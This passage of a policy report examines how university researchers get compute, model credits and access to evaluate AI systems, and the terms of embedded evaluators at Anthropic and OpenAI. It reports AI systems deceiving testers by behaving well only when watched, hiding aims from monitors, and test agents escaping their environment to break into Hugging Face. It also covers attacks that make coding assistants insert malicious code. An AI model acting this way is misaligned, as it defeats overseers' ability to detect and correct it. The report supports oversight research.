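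### How much of NAIRR goes to safety research

NSF's public totals do not separate safety or evaluation projects from the rest. Antypas's 2025 presentation divides computing time by scientific category, and safety work could fall under several categories. The kinds of projects NSF has asked researchers to propose give an indirect indication of its support for safety and evaluation work, and these requests have changed since the pilot began.

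In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot centred its first call on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its examples of suitable projects began with testing and evaluating AI systems and included assuring that models obey safety guarantees. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists language model safety among the topics of the first awards. The next call, which opened in May 2024, included AI safety as one of 13 focus areas. The 2026 list has six areas, and none mentions safety. The closest covers methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust".

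Safety researchers can still apply. NAIRR gives benchmarking models for capabilities, security and trust as an example of suitable use, and reviewers may accept projects outside the focus areas. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists eight allocations connected with the University of Utah. One is for detecting misalignment in language models, and another is for testing the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed models. The other six include work on blood disorders, simulations and teaching. NSF's anniversary page features five projects, one of which showed how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Neither list is a random sample, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the share of projects that involve safety.

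An outside researcher could get closer to an answer by sorting the awards on NAIRR's website, which names each lead researcher and describes each allocation. For now, the clearest commitment is OpenAI's promise of up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. The full amount would pay for about 25 evaluations the size of HAL's if they used only OpenAI's models. Anthropic contributed to NAIRR by giving ten researchers working on climate change access to Claude.

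### Other shared computers

Several governments have built or promised computers that university researchers can use for free or at low cost. The computers differ mainly in size and in who may apply to use them.

| Resource | Capacity | Who can use it | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | About 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation on five university machines, shared with other users, plus company contributions | Researchers and educators based in the US | Operations centre to 2031; machines vary |
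| AI Research Resource, Britain | 5,448 advanced GPUs in Bristol and over 1,000 older ones in Cambridge | UK researchers and smaller companies | Government has promised a twentyfold expansion by 2030 |
| AI factories, European Union | 19 sites; the largest machine, in Germany, has about 24,000 GPUs | Researchers and companies, with small firms a priority | Current EU budget ends in 2027 |
| Empire AI, New York | 96 H100s in the first machine, with a larger one to follow | Researchers at member institutions | State money is mostly for building; members share the running costs |
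| Utah AI Factory | 264 GPUs of a type slightly newer than the H100 | Researchers, educators and innovators in Utah | Five-year partnership |
| CalCompute, California | None yet; a plan is due by 1 January 2027 | Still to be decided | Depends on a vote of money by the legislature |
| National Deep Inference Fabric, United States | Large open models on a shared machine with 456 H100s | Researchers who study models' internal workings | One NSF award of about $9 million, made in 2024 |

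For a British group with no money for hardware, the Bristol machine is the most useful of these. It has four times as many advanced GPUs as all the university machines on NAIRR's list and serves a much smaller research community, although UK AISI has priority on part of it. The European machines are larger, but the EU built the AI factories mainly to help companies develop products. A professor who wants to audit a chatbot competes with many industrial and scientific users there. Empire AI is important despite its size because the Binghamton testing centre will run on it.

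The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University leads, solves a narrower problem for alignment researchers, who often want to read or change the signals inside a model while it runs. Storing a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s. Running it takes more, and few academic groups can reserve even ten. The Fabric keeps such models loaded on a shared machine, so many groups can study one copy. A researcher sends it a short program specifying which signals to record or alter, and receives the results. Antypas describes the goal as letting scientists probe models with a trillion parameters.

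All of these facilities work best for open models. A GPU-hour in Bristol will not pay for a query to Claude or ChatGPT.

### Credits from Anthropic and OpenAI

Groups without grant money for tokens can ask AI companies for model credits. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) lists six programmes for researchers that Anthropic and OpenAI were running on 19 September 2026.

| Programme | What it provides | Stated duration |
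|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 365 days |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | None |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | None |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 365 days |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | None |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mixed | 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk work |

Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups, each an account for one person to use its assistant. Seats help a chemist search the literature or write code, but an evaluator running thousands of identical, automatically recorded tests needs credits for the programming interface.

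Only two of the six programmes are meant mainly for people who study the models themselves. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough to run one model through the 200 tasks in the earlier example once but not twice. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives credits for work on AI safety and alignment, and its public terms include no end date. Anthropic's own fellows, with about $15,000 of computing power a month, can run far more experiments than a university researcher on standard credits.

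Both companies decide who receives credits, for which topics, and whether to renew them. They can also change or close a programme, or suspend an account. These decisions can damage a study even when the company isn't hostile. If a company ends a programme after a group has tested three of six models, the group must pay to test the rest or publish a comparison of only three.

Evaluators who rely on a company's service also can't be sure the model stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name or telling users, and that a change to OpenAI's interface broke several of their agents. With an open model, a group can keep the weights and repeat the test years later. Credits give a group access to what a company currently sells, so they are a poor basis for comparisons over several years unless the group also keeps complete logs.

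### Lavinda's study of the authorization gap

A company can award credits or seats that a university then does not let its researchers use. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between being awarded access and being permitted to use it for the intended work. Her study surveys access programmes and describes one researcher's attempt to get permission.

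For the survey, Lavinda collected the public documents of 15 access programmes on 19 September 2026. She included the ten that provided advanced models or computing power for AI, named academic or nonprofit researchers as users, published their terms openly, and were accepting applications or had announced a future round. Six were the company programmes listed above. The others were NAIRR and schemes at the University of Toronto, Stanford and a consortium in Connecticut. She excluded three programmes because their deadlines had passed, and two general cloud credit schemes because their pages did not mention AI.

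Lavinda wrote a guide with ten questions, tried it on three programmes, revised it once and then made no further changes. The guide was applied to all ten programmes in two AI-assisted passes, each without access to the other's answers. She reported both results where they differed.

She expected to find many hidden requirements, meaning steps that only a university could complete and that the programme didn't list as conditions. Both passes found just three across the ten programmes. The rules on who could apply were mostly clear, with nine programmes stating at least one condition. What happened after an award was much less so:

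- Six programmes did not state how long access would last.
- Seven reported no measure of whether people used the access or what they achieved with it.
- Five programmes in one pass, and seven in the other, did not say who was responsible for how the tool was used or for people added to an account.
- Eight programmes in one pass, and nine in the other, did not show a clear route from the award to the intended use that needed no further action by the university.

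The last of these findings sounds the most serious but has the weakest support. It combines definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and the two passes gave the same answer for only five of the ten programmes. They agreed completely on duration, but Lavinda's study records no stated duration for NAIRR even though NAIRR's own training slides give 12 months. Her method measured what applicants could learn from a programme's main public pages, and some of the missing terms exist in other documents. Both passes relied on AI models and followed the same guide, so they may also have made the same mistakes.

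The second part follows a request Lavinda made herself. A company had awarded her a workspace with 25 seats for a scientific team at an unnamed US university, and the company's terms let her add members of her laboratory. Under the university's policy, however, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, and the department would pass the request on for checks.

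Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace for scientific literature, public datasets and other unrestricted information, and what approval she needed. Her request excluded confidential data. The system created a ticket automatically, but 18 days later, when she stopped collecting evidence, nobody had approved or refused the request, asked for documents or told her who would decide. The university still hadn't replied when she published the study.

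The company could count the 25 seats as awarded during those weeks, although her students weren't allowed to use them. Such a delay could do more harm to an evaluation group, because OpenAI's credits expire after a year and access to an unreleased model may last only days. The case makes it plausible that a university with too few IT and contracts staff wastes free access from a company.

This case does not show that such delays are common, since Lavinda chose it because she was involved in it. The wait was at least 18 days, as the request was still open. The evidence doesn't explain the silence. The IT department may have been short of staff, the request may have reached the wrong person, or someone may have been working on it without writing back. The study doesn't establish that the university was in financial difficulty or that it had answered faster in better years, so the case isn't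 evidence that budget cuts cause such delays. Her project was also in ordinary science, and a request to attack a model's safeguards might meet more resistance or get more attention.

A larger study could settle some of this at little cost. Lavinda proposes that programmes record how many awards lead to real use, how long that takes, whether the university has cleared the work, and whether the use continues after a fixed period such as 90 days. She also wants universities to publish who decides on requests, what documents are required and how long decisions take. The University of Maryland already publishes separate instructions for individual, purchased and centrally managed Claude accounts, including where it offers no central support.

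## What university researchers can test from outside AI companies

A university group that has model credits, and permission to use them, can test any model on public sale, but usually only as a customer would, by sending messages and reading the replies. This is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English, but may not be enough for others, such as whether the chatbot is lying.

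### From black-box to white-box access

The access companies give outside evaluators ranges from what any customer has to a fairly deep look at a model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

Evaluators with black-box access can count how often a model does something in situations they choose, but they can't try every input. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger.

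A company can make black-box access more informative without revealing anything inside the model. It can supply a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also switch off the filters around the model, or show the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before answering. University groups that test the public product seldom get any of this. If they ask the model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, they learn that the safeguards worked that time, but little about what the model could do without them.

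Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples. Log-probabilities, for example, show how likely the model was to choose each word. With them, an evaluator can see that a model had a 1 per cent chance of answering "yes" without asking the same question hundreds of times. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

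With white-box access, evaluators can read and change all the signals inside a model. For example, they can look for an internal pattern that accompanies lying, or alter a signal and see how the answer changes. Researchers already do this with open models. A company could allow it for a closed model through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

| Question | Access that can answer it |
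|---|---|
| Does a public chatbot treat two groups of users differently? | Black-box |
| How easily can users get round a product's safeguards? | Black-box, with permission to attack the product |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Helpful-only version or fine-tuning |
| Do the model's internal signals show that it is lying? | Hidden layers, through grey-box or white-box access |
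| Does the company follow its own safety policy? | Documents, records and staff |

Evaluators also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in ability. They suggest white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a step-change in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

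Many evaluators want deeper access because models have become good at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model able to tell a test from real use could behave well until its release and differently afterwards. Researchers who read only its replies during testing would see only the good behaviour. Signals inside the model might reveal the deception if researchers know what to look for.

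### How far data and computing power can replace access

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Auditors would have less reason to insist on it if they could get the same results with more queries or better tools. Goyal and Cen of Carnegie Mellon University and Ho of Stanford tested whether they could in November, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

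Their method starts from something whose true answer the researchers already know, such as which of a model's replies are lies. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to play the auditor. The probe receives only what an auditor with given resources would see, learns from labelled examples, and then has to judge examples it has not met before. The researchers repeat this for many combinations of three resources:

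- Access is how much of the model the probe sees. It begins with the final answer, then adds the score behind that answer (for a language model, the word probabilities), then the hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output.
- Data is the number of queries.
- Compute is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.

Combinations of access depth and query count that score equally well form curves, like contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries. The team ran each combination 64 times with different random choices to see how much the results varied by chance.

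| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | Four open-weight language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

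The classifiers take five numbers, one of which marks group membership, and answer yes or no, as a loan-screening program might. The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average answers for the two groups, and it runs from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers with gaps of many sizes, and the probe had to estimate each gap. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

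An auditor can measure the gap between a classifier's rates of yes answers for two groups from its outputs alone, given enough of them. Suppose the classifier returns yes for half of each group. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the measured gap is 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 queries it is one point. At three cents a query, the larger test would cost $300. A university group can therefore do this kind of audit well without any help from the company except, perhaps, credits.

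In the second task, the auditor had to catch a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the yes or no was wrong but looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that the probe scored a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes or no stayed at about 0.5, however large it was and however many queries it had. On average, adding the score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

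An auditor who sees only final answers has no trade-off to make in this case. But outside researchers can also guard against a company that treats auditors specially by testing through ordinary customer accounts that the company can't identify as theirs, which embedded evaluators can't easily do.

The lie-detection task used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model judged about 450 statements as true or false, sometimes with an instruction to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model misjudged a statement when instructed to deceive but judged it correctly without that instruction. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

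| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer thus raised the probe's score slightly more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts did. The first layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The results also differed a good deal between models. Using the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A law that set a minimum level of access based on trials of one model could easily set the wrong level for another.

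The trade between transcripts and access did not hold when the probes were tested on new kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others. They did no better than chance (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral) in a setting where a model changed its usual answer because the user had mentioned a harmful purpose. More transcripts usually lowered scores on new kinds of lies slightly, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned features of one kind of lie rather than of lying in general. White-box access alone would therefore not resolve Apollo Research's concern about models that deceive their testers, because a real deception would probably differ from the examples used to train the detector.

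These results come from small experiments. The classifiers have fewer than 1,000 parameters each, the largest probe has 200,000, and the language models are open ones that were already well behind the leading models in 2026. The contour plots show only the best of the 64 runs, which makes every combination look better than it typically performs. The finding that compute matters little for lie detection refers only to the size of the probe. It does not count the processors needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model, which most university groups lack. The method also requires full access to the models, so researchers can apply it to a closed model only with the company's help.

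Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should set access, data and compute together for each purpose, not access alone. Universities can use this in negotiations with companies. When an audit concerns a model's outputs, a company that won't show the model's internals can offer more queries instead, with little loss to the audit.

### What university groups have measured

Some of the best-known university evaluations are done without querying a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is based on what companies disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering their training data, computing power, tests and the use of their models. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers collected the information for the other six. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney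 scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that drop is because the group rewrote many indicators and added companies, including the low-scoring xAI. But companies that had taken part before also scored lower, OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29, and some stopped publishing information they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reports how much computing power and energy it used for training.

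In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators as a result of taking part in the index, which also contributed to the EU's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. The work suits a university because its value comes from repeating it and the 2025 edition took a year. Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The group says it had finished the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

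The same approach works for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. The researchers, most of them at universities such as Cambridge, Washington and MIT, chose these from 95 candidates and filled in 45 fields about each, using public documents and some correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents' behaviour. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents.

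Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23 per cent responded, and just four companies gave substantive comments. An empty field may mean that a developer ran a test and kept the result private, so the index is much better evidence of how little buyers and regulators can find out than of how safe the agents are. A developer could also score well by publishing a great deal about an unsafe product.

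In June 2025, researchers at Berkeley published CyberGym, a security benchmark built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source software projects. An agent gets a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The best agent in the first tests succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, and the agents also found 15 unreported flaws. Newer models score several times higher. Anthropic now runs CyberGym on its own models and publishes the scores. A benchmark can therefore get much wider use than its makers could afford to give it, but the company then runs the test and decides what to report.

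Outside researchers can also run studies that no company is likely to commission. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested AI systems with prompts about news stories that reflected badly on AI companies. A second model then scored each reply on scales from 1 to 5, including how favourable its tone was and whether it left out damaging facts. Some systems played down controversies about their own makers more than those about other companies. Researchers need only black-box access to find this bias because it appears in the text that users read. However, a scoring model made by one of the companies could share the bias under study.

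None of these projects had to wait for a company's permission. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, lists speed, greater numbers and a wider range of expertise among the advantages independent testers have over in-house or contracted ones. A university group loses the advantage of speed if it must first hire a student or wait for a grant.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

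The most systematic evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that academics, government institutes and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and then narrowed them down:

- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.
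- 179 of these met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

A company's action counted as a response only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and credited the outside finding. This test probably understates what companies do, because they may fix a problem quietly or train a better model without saying which report prompted the change. Some findings also concern models that the company had replaced before the report was public. The 86 per cent is therefore best read as the share of serious findings for which the public can't tell whether the company acted.

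Even so, 25 documented responses in more than three years is a poor record for the companies, because saying publicly what they had changed would have taken little effort. Governments did little better. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had been taken up in policy to some extent, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The headline figures combine academic reports with those of government institutes, so they don't show whether companies take professors less seriously than officials. That seems likely, because institutes such as UK AISI often test models before release, when a company can still change them easily.

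Casper also co-wrote the AI Agent Index and Charnock and colleagues' paper on access, and he has long argued for stronger outside oversight. This doesn't discredit the count, but a second team should repeat the classification, since the result depends heavily on what someone considers a proportionate response. A university can publish a finding but cannot require a response. The Belfer Center paper recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up like those in food, drug and transport safety.

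### What outsiders cannot reach

A company may use a new model for months before selling it, and outsiders can't study it during that time unless the company invites them. Companies do let a few evaluators in before release, so ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups somewhat overstated the problem when they told the US Senate in a September 2026 letter that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. But the companies choose the evaluators and set the terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI reported that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. Google DeepMind paid its testers for their time, and its own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

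Companies' internal use of AI is even harder to examine. Their staff use agents to write code and run experiments, often with wider permissions than customers' agents have. GovAI notes that most third-party evaluations have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems. A professor can test whether a public model tries to avoid supervision in an artificial setting, but not whether the company's supervision would catch such attempts.

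Companies also hold the logs of what users and agents did and which alarms went off. Without them, researchers can estimate how often a chatbot fails but not how many people it harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of 100 test conversations about eating disorders, the number of people at risk depends on how many such conversations take place, which only the company knows. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose especially little about how people use their models and the effects of that use.

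## Evaluators working inside AI companies and the place of universities

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can read internal documents, question staff and study a model during training. By the end of November Anthropic and OpenAI had named six organisations for this work, none of them a university.

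### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only after its training had finished, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only company staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where agents run. Apollo's third reason for embedding evaluators is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

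Apollo Research had set out a more detailed argument in July in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The paper considers a model that starts to pursue its own aims partway through training, when its reasoning text might still reveal them. If the model later learns to act on those aims only when nobody is watching, and its reasoning also becomes unreadable, a tester who sees only the finished version finds no sign of them.

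The company's own repairs could have the same effect. If staff respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on examples that read better, after enough rounds the text will look clean whether or not the model's behaviour has improved. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see intermediate versions of the model, the training data and a record of what staff changed and why.

Apollo admits that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge, so nobody knows how well these inspections would work. Apollo also plans to carry out the inspections, which gives it an interest in the argument. The point about procedures is easier to accept because it holds even if no model ever schemes. GovAI recommended in September that companies start with three areas: how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well aligned the models are. It wants continuous assessments,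 with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 showed how little outsiders could normally see. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of the only outside investigation, in which three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

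Two of the three investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR and Redwood Research, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, and they had six days to understand those 18 days of activity by many agents. They state that, apart from exceptions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but without the statement, readers could not have known whether the report had been censored.

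METR had already tried a broader arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved what METR could disclose in the public report.

### The September pledges and the Forum's letter

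Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first of the autumn's pledges in an essay that called on the industry to slow development. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei wanted each leading company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others, and he compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

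Gyges, a blogger, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has the government's authority, while Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check. That goes too far, since METR has since published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to announce, but his point about authority still applies to every arrangement that followed.

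On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also made public statements in favour of embedding. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which more than 100 people signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Daniel Ho of Stanford, one of the three researchers behind the November study of what auditors need. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

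1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, and they have no other significant business with the companies.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies get a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
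4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators, and funding continues after unflattering findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

A university group could meet most of these conditions as easily as a nonprofit. The rule on other business might cause trouble, because universities are also customers of AI companies. The California State University system, for example, bought ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students in 2025. The Forum does not say in its letter how large a contract must be to count as significant.

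### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic announced its first new partner, Accenture, on the day the letter came out. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

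The choice fits badly with the first of the Forum's conditions. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A consultancy that sells work based on Claude has a reason not to find fault with the model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

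On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published its first results from this closer access three weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR's agreement let it disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

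OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the assessors' terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's own.

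| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings to be published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is only provisionally agreed |
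| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no payment beyond computing and equipment |

These terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

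Goodfire's role differs most from independent evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. According to a report he cites, OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a team that writes mainly for the developer's engineers is not there to inform the public.

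Some university researchers do related work through nonprofits, as Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt does at Transluce. A university could still take part directly, either through Anthropic's continuing talks or at another company that supported embedding evaluators.

### What may keep universities out

The best-documented obstacle is control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. The assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before any academic publication, and they had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential. A university that refuses to give sponsors a veto over publication could not have signed these contracts.

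The 2026 agreements are less restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and both groups can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Universities could probably accept these terms, since many of their industry contracts already let a sponsor delay a paper for a month or two to remove confidential information. However, Transluce can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those results go unredacted to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Universities would find this harder to accept, because a professor could spend six weeks studying such a model and have nothing to publish about it.

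Doctoral students would have more to lose, because a thesis normally has to be public. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. A student could lose a chapter based on such conversations if OpenAI declined to confirm the information. One of the 2025 excerpts ends confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. A first-year student could wait that long, but one about to finish could not. A supervisor who had not signed the same agreement would also be unable to discuss the work with the student.

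American universities have another legal reason to be wary of limits on publication. US export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A university that accepts such limits can lose the exemption, and might then need a licence before a foreign student handles controlled technology. In computer science, where most full-time graduate students come from abroad, the licence requirement could affect most of a research group.

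These terms and rules are all documented, but the claim that they explain the absence of universities is an inference, as are the practical reasons that follow.

Time is probably one of them. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, when professors are marking exams. A professor on a one-semester sabbatical could manage four months, but a whole team would struggle to take leave together. OpenAI signed its agreements about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. A good university contracts office can work that fast, though Olga Lavinda's university had not answered a simpler request after 18 days.

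Security rules are another likely reason. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and supplies the devices they use. Apollo distinguishes between two kinds of secrets. Some, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, and a company can protect them by keeping them on its own machines. Others are ideas that someone could pass on in a few sentences, and only a confidentiality agreement protects those. Companies may worry more about a professor whose students go on to work for several competitors than about a full-time evaluator, although financial auditors routinely handle the same conflict.

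Liability could prevent a contract even if both sides wanted one. A company that gives an evaluator access to its trade secrets may ask the evaluator's employer to cover the losses from a leak, and many American state universities cannot legally promise that.

Universities have solved such problems before by setting up separate units. Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory does restricted defence work with its own full-time staff, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute does similar work on computer security. An AI evaluation unit of this kind could keep secrets and respond quickly, but it would need steady funding, which a university with a deficit is unlikely to provide.

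Companies may simply have chosen evaluators they already knew. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's alignment techniques. If familiarity was the reason, better contract terms alone would not bring universities in, and universities would have to start with smaller projects.

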